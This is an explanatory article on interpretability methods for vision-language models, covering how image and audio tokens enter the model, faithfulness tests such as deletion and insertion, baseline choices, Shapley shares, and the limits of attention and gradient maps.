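# Attributing vision-language model outputs to image, audio and text inputs

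## What does it mean to say that part of an input caused an answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. Some VLMs also take sound or video. Nothing in the reply shows whether a given word came from the picture, the question, or what the model learned in training about how such questions are usually answered. Attribution is the attempt to find out by scoring how much each part of the input, or each part of the network, contributed to a particular output.

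In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) wrote questions such as "What is on the bed?" for 100 images, began the model's reply with "It is a", and recorded the next word. If a photo showed a cat lying on a bed and the next word was "cat", the reply would be the same whether the model had used the part of the photo with the cat in it, inferred a cat from a litter tray in the corner, or relied on "cat" being a common answer to questions about beds.

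### From the photograph to the word

Many experiments on this problem used LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Current models are far stronger, but LLaVA-1.5 is small and simple, and researchers still use it. For example, *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding superfluous image tokens, includes it among its test models. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from an image encoder called CLIP, a small connecting network called the projector, and a 7- or 13-billion-parameter language model called Vicuna.

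The software first resizes the bedroom photo to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. CLIP then turns each patch into a vector. Its developers trained it on pairs of images and captions so that an image and its own caption would produce similar vectors. CLIP can use information from every patch when it computes the vector for any one of them, so the vector for a piece of duvet may already contain information about the cat lying next to it.

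The projector then converts each vector into the language model's input format. In the first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix multiplication that made the image vectors the same length as the word vectors. The projector in LLaVA-1.5 has two layers. Its 576 output vectors are the image tokens. Neo and colleagues note that at this stage, decoding these tokens with the model's vocabulary gives nothing meaningful.

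The image tokens go in front of the text, as a prefix (*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such models, describes the arrangement in those terms). The language model therefore receives one long sequence, with the bedroom first and "What is on the bed? It is a" after it. It processes that sequence in layers. At layer $l$ the vector $h$ at position $i$ becomes

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

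where $a$ is the output of an attention unit and $f$ the output of a feed-forward unit. Each layer adds to the running total and replaces nothing outright. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel, from which every unit reads and to which every unit writes.

A feed-forward unit works on one position at a time, and only attention moves information between positions. The experiments in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) rely on this fact. For each position, an attention head (one of several that run side by side in a layer) computes how well that position's "query" matches the "keys" of the positions it may read. It turns these matches into weights that sum to one, then brings over a weighted mix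 of those positions' contents. Attention is therefore the only way evidence about the cat can get from the image positions to the end of the sequence, where the model produces its next word.

A causal mask adds minus infinity to the match score of every later position, which makes its weight zero, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In a model that puts the image before the question, the image tokens therefore receive no information from the question, and their vectors are identical in every layer whether the question is about the bed or the curtains. Any selection of the cat over the curtains has to happen at the text positions.

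After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix and converts the result into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which might be 0.90 for "cat". To produce a longer reply, the model appends the chosen word to the sequence and runs again, so the early words of an answer become part of the input for the later ones.

Sound enters the model in the same way. *Voxtral* (2025) describes an audio encoder, an adapter that serves as the projector, and a language model that processes the adapter's output alongside text. In the model described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), each audio token represents about 160 milliseconds of sound.

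### What gets a score

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as a function that scores chosen parts of a system for one given output. The parts may be input features, training examples or network components. Attribution to training data is a separate subject. For a VLM, "input features" covers two distinct things.

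"Part of an input" can mean a region of the raw input, such as the pixels that show the cat, or a token inside the model, such as the image tokens at the cat's position in the grid. These differ because CLIP mixes information between patches. Painting over the cat's pixels removes the cat from everything downstream, but overwriting the image tokens at the cat's position leaves any information about the cat that CLIP has already copied into the duvet's tokens.

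A third target for attribution is the model's internal components, which can be attention heads, single neurons, or features (learned directions in activation space). A high score for one attention head may show that it carried the information that led to the answer "cat", but connecting that head to a place in the photograph takes further work.

An attribution also depends on which part of the output it explains. The words "It" and "cat" in the same reply can depend on quite different parts of the input, and an attribution for the whole sentence combines them.

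To say that the cat's patches caused the answer is to say that the answer would have been less likely if those patches had been different. But no replacement for the patches is neutral. An experimenter can turn them grey, blur them, swap in an average vector, or paste in a dog. Each replacement sets up a different comparison, so the scores can depend on which one is used.

### Faithful or merely plausible

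In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A heat map that highlights the cat in an image is plausible, but nobody can tell whether it is faithful just by looking at it, because that depends on the network. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

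They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though none of the highlights would correctly explain what the model used.

Comparing a map with boxes people have drawn around objects has the same problem. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (*RISE*, 2018) point out that a classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them. A map that correctly highlights the grass would then fail the comparison, and a wrong one that highlights the cow would pass.

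The explanation that agrees best with human readers may not be the one that best identifies the words a model relies on. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of text classifiers, including one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It compared attention weights with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention weights agreed better with the passages that human readers had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where higher means closer agreement). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention weights.

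Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Current work on VLMs uses a definition that is easy to measure. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution as faithful to the extent that removing its higher-ranked tokens makes the probability of the response drop faster. This is narrower than requiring an attribution to reflect how the model reached its output, because it tests only which parts of the input the output depends on, not how the network used them.

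### Necessary or sufficient

Dependence itself has two sides. Evidence is necessary if removing it breaks the answer, and sufficient if it produces the answer alone. DeYoung and colleagues turned these into two scores. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full input $x$, and $r$ for the selected evidence:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

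A high comprehensiveness score means that the answer becomes much less probable when the evidence is removed. For sufficiency, a score near zero is good, because it means that the evidence alone supports the answer about as well as the whole input does. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to VLMs. Its method, EAGLE, searches for image regions that keep the answer probable when shown alone and make it improbable when hidden.

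The bedroom example shows why one score is not enough. If there are two cats on the bed, either may be sufficient for "cat" while neither is necessary, so hiding them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. If there is instead one cat on the bed and a dog on the floor, the patches that show the bed may be necessary, because they show which animal the question is about, but they would not produce "cat" on their own.

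When a question mentions a bed, the text alone can make "pillow" a likely answer, so the image may be irrelevant. This is an effect of the language prior, which is what the model would expect without looking at the image. Neo and colleagues avoided pillows in questions about beds for this reason. For a larger set of 4,318 images, they kept only those in which the model named an object correctly and then failed once noise covered it. This control is sensible, but it makes the image evidence in their set necessary by construction. Their results therefore can't show how often image evidence is necessary for ordinary questions.

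### Deletion and insertion tests

An attribution map usually ranks every patch, so a test has to evaluate the whole ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that most later work has adopted in some form. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes patches from the image, highest score first, and records the probability of the answer after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores patches in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the resulting probability curve. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion, because the probability falls early, and a large area for insertion, because it recovers early.

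Suppose an image has only four patches: the cat's head, the cat's body, the bed and the wall. The probability of "cat" is 0.90 with every patch visible and 0.10 with every patch hidden. Map A ranks the patches head, body, bed, wall. Map B ranks them bed, head, body, wall, perhaps because the question mentions the bed.

| Test | Start | After 1 patch | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
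| Map A, deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Map A does best on both tests. The same numbers give DeYoung and colleagues' two scores for Map A's top two patches, which together cover the whole cat. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. In this made-up case, the cat is close to both necessary and sufficient for the answer.

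A VLM writes sentences, whereas an image classifier outputs a label, so the tests need some adapting. Yuan and colleagues hold the model's original response fixed and measure how probable it remains as they remove image tokens, or image and text tokens together. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales the log-probability of the response, using the blank image and the full image as endpoints, and reports it after changes to 5, 15 and 30 percent of the pixels. The direction of the scale varies between papers, which matters when comparing their results. *DEX-AR* (2026) measures perplexity, which rises as a response becomes less probable, so a larger deletion area is better.

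The tests give the model partly erased photos, which are unlike ordinary inputs, and rescaling does not fix this. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region restored onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they used flat grey, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because deletion's early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion begins far from it. The paper also finds that sharply concentrated maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. A method can therefore rank high on one test and low on the other without being more or less faithful overall.

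The scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of random attribution scores from 0.05 to 0.65 on one text dataset by detecting the test's cut-down inputs and handling them differently. The classifier's accuracy on normal inputs did not change. This is unlikely to happen to a VLM by accident, but it shows that a model's behaviour on cut-down inputs may not match its behaviour on whole ones.

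### The families of methods

Some methods observe what happens inside the network during an ordinary run, while others intervene by changing something and comparing the outputs. Chen and colleagues object to maps built from activations because, they argue, such maps lack a direct causal link between input and output.

Researchers can study a feature in an image encoder by observation or by intervention. They can observe which images activate it most. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) instead switch the feature on while the model receives an empty image, and prompt the language model to describe what is there. Intervention gives better evidence of causation, provided that the altered run still resembles the normal one.

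| Family | What it measures | Access needed | Observes or intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | How much weight text positions give to each image token | Attention weights | Observes |
| Gradient maps | How sensitive the output is to tiny changes in pixels or tokens | Weights and gradients | Observes; estimates the effect of a small change |
| Occlusion | Change in the answer's probability when part of the image or sound is hidden | Inputs and output probabilities | Intervenes on the raw input |
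| Token ablation | Change in the answer when an uninformative vector replaces chosen image tokens | Ability to edit token vectors | Intervenes on tokens |
| Attention knockout | Change in the answer when chosen positions cannot read from others | Ability to edit the attention mask | Intervenes on connections |
| Activation patching | Change in the answer when an activation from another run is copied in | Ability to read and write activations | Intervenes on activations |
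| Logit lens | Which word an intermediate activation decodes to | Activations and the output layer | Observes |
| Neuron studies | Which inputs activate a unit, and what switching it off does | Activations, and write access for the second step | Either |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which features, from a large learned set, make up an activation | Activations and a separately trained network | Observes, unless the researcher also steers or removes a feature |

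## Why does mixing image, sound and text make attribution harder than for text alone?

Many of the methods in this table came from research on text-only language models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* finds that they carry over to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, particularly where a model treats image and text tokens alike. The scores are therefore harder to interpret than to produce. An experimenter who removes an image token doesn't know exactly what information is gone, whereas in a text-only model the vector for "cat" enters the first layer before any other word has affected it, so the experimenter knows what removing it takes away.

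### An image token is not a window on its patch

Researchers usually draw an image token's score on the patch it came from. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) spells out the assumption behind this, that each token keeps its place in the picture even though the encoder has processed all the patches jointly. The token does keep its position in the grid, but its content may have little to do with the patch at that position.

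Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the output vectors in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers occurred at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background. To find out what the outliers contained, the researchers trained linear classifiers on single vectors. The classifiers could recover an ordinary vector's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. On a dataset of aircraft types, however, they identified the aircraft from a single outlier in 79.1% of images, compared with 17.1% from a single ordinary vector.

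Darcet and colleagues concluded that large encoders learn to recognise patches with little useful content, discard what those patches show, and use their tokens to store information about the whole image. In the bedroom photo, a token on the bare wall might hold information about the cat. A heat map that highlighted the wall could therefore be faithful even though it would look like a mistake.

They removed the outliers from the image by training encoders with a few extra tokens that correspond to no patch, called register tokens after the small memory stores in a processor. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues got a similar result without retraining. They traced the outliers in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons. By copying those neurons' activations to another position, they could move an outlier to any patch,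 or out of the image into an added token. When they set the neurons to zero, OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying images fell by about 20%, so the encoder needs this storage somewhere. Some newer models use it deliberately. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), for example, relies on registers to exchange information between images.

It is less clear how far ordinary tokens depart from their patches. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted an image, restored one token at one layer of the encoder, and measured how much of the lost output score came back. They then compared this recovery with how much the token's patch overlapped a box around the relevant object. The correlation was 0.062 across 100 samples in CLIP and ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 in six larger models.

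This is a small, preliminary study, and its overlap measure works poorly for single patches. It divides the shared area by the combined area, so a patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size scores only 0.05. One of the paper's examples of a misplaced token has an overlap of 0.049, so it could be inside the box. But other influential tokens had no overlap, which agrees with what Darcet and colleagues found.

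Text-only models mix information too. After the first layer, the vector at each word's position also contains information from earlier words, and Jiang and colleagues note that language models also have unusually long vectors that attract a lot of attention. But an investigator of a text-only model can intervene before any mixing happens by editing the words, and the equivalent for a VLM is to edit the pixels.

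### There is no blank image

If an experimenter deletes a word from a sentence, the model can still process what remains, even if it is as odd as "What is on the?". But an experimenter who deletes a patch of pixels has to fill the gap with something. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pointed out that whatever fills the gap is itself a valid input. If the experimenter uses black to mark missing patches, the network cannot distinguish a missing patch from one that is actually black.

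Each filling, or baseline, distorts the scores in its own way. *BEE* (2024) notes that a black baseline can hide the importance of black pixels even when they make up the object of interest, so a black cat might get a low score. Blurring preserves colours and coarse shapes, which biases the map towards fine detail. Flat grey or the image's mean colour produces visible rectangles, which can themselves act as evidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces a case in which a classifier labelled a photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after experimenters masked random squares of it. Replacing image tokens with a mean vector avoids the squares, but an average over many photos still contains whatever they have in common.

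Even a tiny difference in the baseline colour can change whether an attribution method passes a faithfulness test. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested occlusion and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the real image, on synthetic images whose background was known to be a very dark grey, (20, 20, 20). Both methods passed the paper's faithfulness tests when the baseline was that grey, but failed when it was pure black, (0, 0, 0).

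The tests used to compare attribution methods have the same weakness. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 methods, using baselines that included noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They also proved that this happens in a purely linear model, where occlusion is among the best methods under a zero baseline and the plain gradient is best under uniform noise. None of the existing baselines they tried both removed the information and kept the image close to normal. A published ranking therefore partly reflects how well each method suits the chosen baseline.

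With a VLM, an experimenter can also leave the image out altogether, which can give a very different answer from blanking it. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to choose driving actions from pictures of a road. The small model SmolVLM kept its original action on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on only 10% when there was no image. The grey test suggests that SmolVLM hardly uses the image, while the no-image test suggests that it depends on it heavily. SmolVLM seems to depend on an image being present, whatever the image shows. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by contrast, chose to stop on all 144 frames under each of the grey, noise and no-image conditions.

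Some models require an image, so *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black picture as its "no image" condition. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) runs black, white, noise and null-image conditions and takes the majority answer. The choice of substitute image may not matter much for coarse outcomes, such as whether a model answers at all. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered instead of declining on 72.6% of questions with a black image and 74.6% with a grey one, with white and noise in between. But an attribution score depends on the probability of a particular answer, which can change a lot while the rate of answering stays the same.

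Another option is to swap in a random real photo, which is a natural input for the model but supplies evidence of its own. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 30,000 questions and five VLMs. The answer's first token stayed the same in 30% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Nearly a third of the questions asked whether an object was present, so some of these matches will be due to chance.

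Silence carries information, even though it seems a natural blank for sound. If the question is whether anyone is speaking, silence is good evidence for "no". Text has this problem too, since researchers often replace words with padding or spaces to keep the length constant. Multimodal attribution differs in that one calculation needs several baselines at once. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) sets the pixels of a missing video frame to zero and replaces a missing word with whitespace. These two replacements may not be equally thorough, so a comparison between video and text depends partly on how well each one removes information.

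### Hundreds of tokens share the same evidence

The question "What is on the bed?" mentions the bed once. The photo may show it in a hundred patches. Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, who look for small sets of image tokens that can support many questions about a picture, treat this overlap as a case of diminishing returns. Write $U(A)$ for how well the model understands the image from a set of tokens $A$, let $B$ be a larger set that includes $A$, and let $v$ be a token in neither. Then, approximately,

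$$U(A \cup \{v\}) - U(A) \;\ge\; U(B \cup \{v\}) - U(B)$$

A new token adds less when the model already has plenty of related evidence. Twenty tokens that each contain enough information to identify the cat therefore behave like the two cats on the bed. Each may score about zero when it alone is removed from the full image (the right-hand side, with $B$ as large as possible), but each scores high when it alone is added to an empty image (the left-hand side).

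Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also has exceptions. Two tokens may be useless separately but informative together, like the two halves of a word on a sign. Ignoring tokens that seem meaningless is also unsafe. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting tokens with little recognisable meaning from removal sometimes maintained or even improved a model's performance.

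How the evidence divides among image tokens depends partly on where the patch grid falls. If a cat's ear straddles four patches, its evidence may be split four ways, and shifting the photo by half a patch would split it differently. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) identifies this dependence as a source of instability and reduces it by combining attribution maps made under different divisions of the image.

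The network's components are also redundant with one another. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, corrupted the image tokens in five VLMs and then restored attention and feed-forward units, first singly and then in groups. Restoring a group had, on average, only 0.32 times the summed effect of restoring its members singly, so adding up single-component scores would have overstated the group's effect about threefold.

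Images are much more redundant than text, so removing a single word is often informative when removing a single image token is not. Text can also be redundant, especially in a long document that repeats a fact.

### Text positions can carry visual content

Once attention has copied information from the image tokens to the text positions, the vector at the word "bed" may contain both the meaning of the word and the fact that a cat is lying there. If an attribution method examines the model at that depth and gives "bed" a high score, the credit may belong to the image. (Later sections cover experiments that measure the routes this information takes.)

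Text-only models have the same difficulty, since the position of a later word can carry the content of an earlier one, but the mistake then shifts credit from one word to another. In a VLM, it can shift credit from the image to the text and wrongly suggest that the model did not use the image at all.

Attribution gets harder as the reply gets longer, because the model's earlier words become part of its input. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, evidence from an officer's cap reaches the final answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". A method that measures only direct contributions to the answer credits those words and gives the cap a low score.

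With a causal mask, image tokens can contain information from any text that comes before them, so they exclude the question only if the image comes first. In a model that interleaves video frames with audio, an audio token can also contain information from earlier frames, so a high score for that token need not mean that the model relied on the sound.

### The contributions do not add up

Suppose an experimenter asks the model the bedroom question under four conditions and records the gain in the log-probability of "cat" over the condition with neither input. The numbers are invented.

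| What the model receives | Gain in log-probability | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither image nor question | 0 | 0.002 |
| Image alone | 1 | 0.006 |
| Question alone | 2 | 0.016 |
| Both | 6 | 0.90 |

The image alone helps a little, since "cat" is one of many things the model could mention. The question alone helps somewhat more, because cats lie on beds. Together they make the answer almost certain.

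Removing the image from the full input lowers the value by 6 − 2 = 4, and removing the question lowers it by 6 − 1 = 5. These drops add up to 9, although the total gain is only 6. Measuring each input alone gives 1 for the image and 2 for the question, which add up to only 3. Both discrepancies come from the interaction between the inputs, which *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates for pairs of image patches and words as the value of both, minus the value of each alone, plus the value of neither. Here it is 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3. Removing either input removes the whole interaction, so adding the two drops counts it twice.

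The interaction can also be negative. If a photo of a noodle dish comes with a caption that names the dish, either one may be enough to identify it. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) uses such a pair to illustrate redundant information, as opposed to synergistic information, which emerges only when both inputs are present. If the gains were 5 for the photo, 5 for the caption and 6 for both, the interaction would be 6 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −4, and removing either input would reduce the gain by only 1.

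The usual way to get shares that add up is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It adds the players in every possible order and averages what each one brings on arrival. With two players there are only two orders. If the image comes first it brings 1, and if it comes second it brings 4. Writing $v$ for the gain in each condition,

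$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{image}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{text})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4) = 2.5$$

The same calculation for the text gives (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, and the two shares sum to 6. Each share equals the input's contribution alone plus half of the interaction (1 + 1.5 and 2 + 1.5).

The equal split is a convention of fairness, and nothing inside the network corresponds to the 2.5. Dividing the interaction in proportion to what each input achieves alone would give the image 2 and the text 4, which also sum to 6. Both divisions are ways of summarising the same four measured gains, so no experiment on the model could show that one is right and the other wrong. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) makes a related criticism of one popular Shapley-based measure,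 which reports only each modality's overall proportion and so discards the interactions.

The shares also depend on the choice of baseline. If a different blank image raised the question-alone gain from 2 to 3 and left the other numbers unchanged, the image's share would fall from 2.5 to 2.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives a general formula that extends the method to any number of modalities. Adding sound to image and text raises the number of conditions from four to eight. *Lluna* (2026) computes exact values over all subsets of modalities for a fixed model, and finds that the leading modality depends on the task. For instance, audio leads on the SIMS dataset, but text leads on MOSI and MELD. An exact calculation for 576 image tokens would need $2^{576}$ conditions, so methods that score patches have to use sampling. Yuan and colleagues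 need only the two-player version, which they use to rescale image scores against text scores.

Words also interact in text-only models (neither "not" nor "good" alone conveys "not good"), and researchers use Shapley values for those models too. Interaction is hard to avoid in multimodal questions because the question usually determines which part of the image matters.

### Each way of combining the inputs needs its own tools

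LLaVA-1.5 puts image and text tokens in a single sequence, and all visual information enters at known positions. An investigator can overwrite those positions, or block the text tokens from attending to them, to test the language model's use of the image separately from the encoder. However, image and text tokens share attention weights that sum to one. Blocking the image therefore increases the weight on the text, which may cause some of the change in the answer.

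Other models keep image vectors out of the text sequence and let text positions access them through separate cross-attention layers, which make up 8 of the 40 layers in Llama-3.2-Vision. An investigator can switch off these layers while the ordinary text layers keep running, which isolates the visual pathway more cleanly than is possible when image and text share a sequence. But the weights in a cross-attention layer sum to one over the image alone, so they can show how attention is distributed within the image but not how much the model relied on the image rather than the question. The text sequence also has no image positions to overwrite or decode, so methods that depend on them have to be applied elsewhere in the model.

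Liu, Zhong and colleagues studied five VLMs from four model families, and each family needed its own adapter to run the same patching experiment. The models had between 28 and 48 layers, so the researchers compared components by relative depth instead of layer number. Text-only models vary in depth too, but they receive input in much the same way, as one sequence of word vectors, so moving an experiment from one to another usually takes less work.

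A third design trains one network on mixed image and text tokens from the start, so there is no earlier text-only version to compare it with, and an investigator has to estimate its language prior by blanking the image. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* uses InstructBLIP's language model alone as the no-image condition, because InstructBLIP's developers left that model unchanged when they added vision. LLaVA's developers altered theirs, so the paper gives LLaVA a null image instead. If a network trained on mixed tokens represents images with a fixed list of discrete tokens, an investigator can swap image tokens as easily as words, but the list might not include a token that means "nothing here".

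## Do attention and gradient maps show what the model looked at?

Attention maps need only an ordinary run of the model, so the experimenter doesn't have to find a blank image. The experimenter gives the model the real photo and question, records the attention weights, and draws them over the photo. Most gradient maps add one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes inside the network. Both kinds of map take little compute and often look convincing.

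### How the maps are made

In the bedroom example, the model produces "cat" at the last position in the sequence. In every layer, each attention head assigns a weight from that position to each of the 576 image tokens. To make a raw attention map, the experimenter averages these weights over the heads and a range of layers, arranges the averages in the 24 × 24 grid, and enlarges the grid to fit the photo. The choice of layers and heads can change the map considerably, and there is no rule for choosing them.

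A raw map covers only what the last position reads directly. If the word "bed" has already read the cat's tokens and the last position then reads "bed", the map misses the cat. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced for text models in 2020, follows these indirect routes. It averages the heads in each layer $l$ into one matrix $A^l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for information that stays where it is, and multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

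$$R = \hat{A}^L \cdots \hat{A}^2 \hat{A}^1, \qquad \hat{A}^l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A^l + I)$$

Suppose "bed" gives a cat token a weight of 0.4 in the first layer, and the last position gives "bed" a weight of 0.3 in the second. Halving both weights and multiplying them gives 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which this route adds to the cat token's score. The calculation treats attention weights as the proportions in which information mixes, and it leaves out the feed-forward units.

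Raw attention and rollout also give the same map whichever word the experimenter wants to explain. At the last position, the map for "cat" is also the map for "dog". Gradient-weighted attention fixes this by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the chosen word's score $y$ with respect to that weight. It then drops negative products and averages over the $H$ heads:

$$G = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\!\left(0,\; A^h \odot \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h}\right)$$

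where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A weight now counts only if raising it slightly would raise the score for "cat".

Gradient maps can also mislead, because gradients measure only the effect of a tiny change. Let $h$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, be how visible the cat's head and body are, and suppose the model's score for "cat" is $F = h + b - hb$. Either part alone, if fully visible, gives the full score of 1. When both are fully visible, the gradient for the head is $1 - b = 0$ and the gradient for the body is also zero, so a plain gradient map would suggest that no part of the cat mattered.

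Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$. The score for pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, if nothing is visible in the baseline, the head and body are both visible to degree $\alpha$ along the path, so the gradient for each is $1 - \alpha$. This averages ½ over the path, so the head and body each get a score of ½, and the two scores sum to 1.

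The scores always sum to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It follows from the chain rule, because the slope of $F$ along the path is the sum of each pixel's gradient times that pixel's change, and integrating the slope gives the total change in $F$. If the probability of "cat" is 0.90 for the photo and 0.10 for the baseline, the scores must sum to 0.80. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the path, so experimenters can check its accuracy against that total.

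Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but it doesn't guarantee that they fall on the right pixels. The sum also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a blurred photo that gives "cat" a probability of 0.30, the scores must sum to 0.60 instead. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for the pixels of a black cat, so they score zero whatever effect they have. Integrated gradients therefore has the blank-image problem again, which the other maps avoid.

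### What an attention weight leaves out

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, write out what one attention head adds to the vector at position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that converts $x_j$ into the vector that the attention weight scales. An attention map shows only $\alpha$. A weight of 0.60 on a token whose converted vector has length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A weight of 0.05 on a token whose converted vector has length 4 adds one of length 0.20, which is more than three times as long.

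Even the length of the added vector does not reveal its effect on the answer. The vector might push the model towards "cat" or towards "dog", or it might have no effect on later layers. Much of the processing also happens after attention has read from the image. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, measured the correct word's lead over its nearest rival at each layer. At the layer where visual information had its clearest effect, feed-forward units supplied 82.1% of the growth in that lead in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 68.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 47.6% in PaliGemma-3B. Those units may have been processing information that attention had just brought from the image, but an attention map does not show what they did with it.

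### Tokens that attract attention whatever the question

Kang and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5 gave high attention to a few image tokens unrelated to the word it was processing. These tokens stayed in the same places whether the word was "knife" or "cup". The researchers called them visual attention sinks, after the attention sinks already known in language models, such as the marker at the start of a text.

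They recognised sinks by unusually large activations in particular dimensions of the token's vector. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two in which the start marker has huge values in the underlying language model. With $D_{\text{sink}}$ as this set of dimensions and $D$ as the length of the vector, the test value is

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_{k} x[k]^2}}$$

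A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20, meaning one of these dimensions is at least twenty times as large as the vector's typical entry.

Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks. The model's performance hardly changed, but it dropped considerably when they blocked the same number of random image tokens. Despite their high attention weights, the sinks also added much shorter vectors to the text positions than other image tokens did. Most sinks were in the background, so an ordinary attention map of the bedroom might be brightest on a patch of wall that the model barely used.

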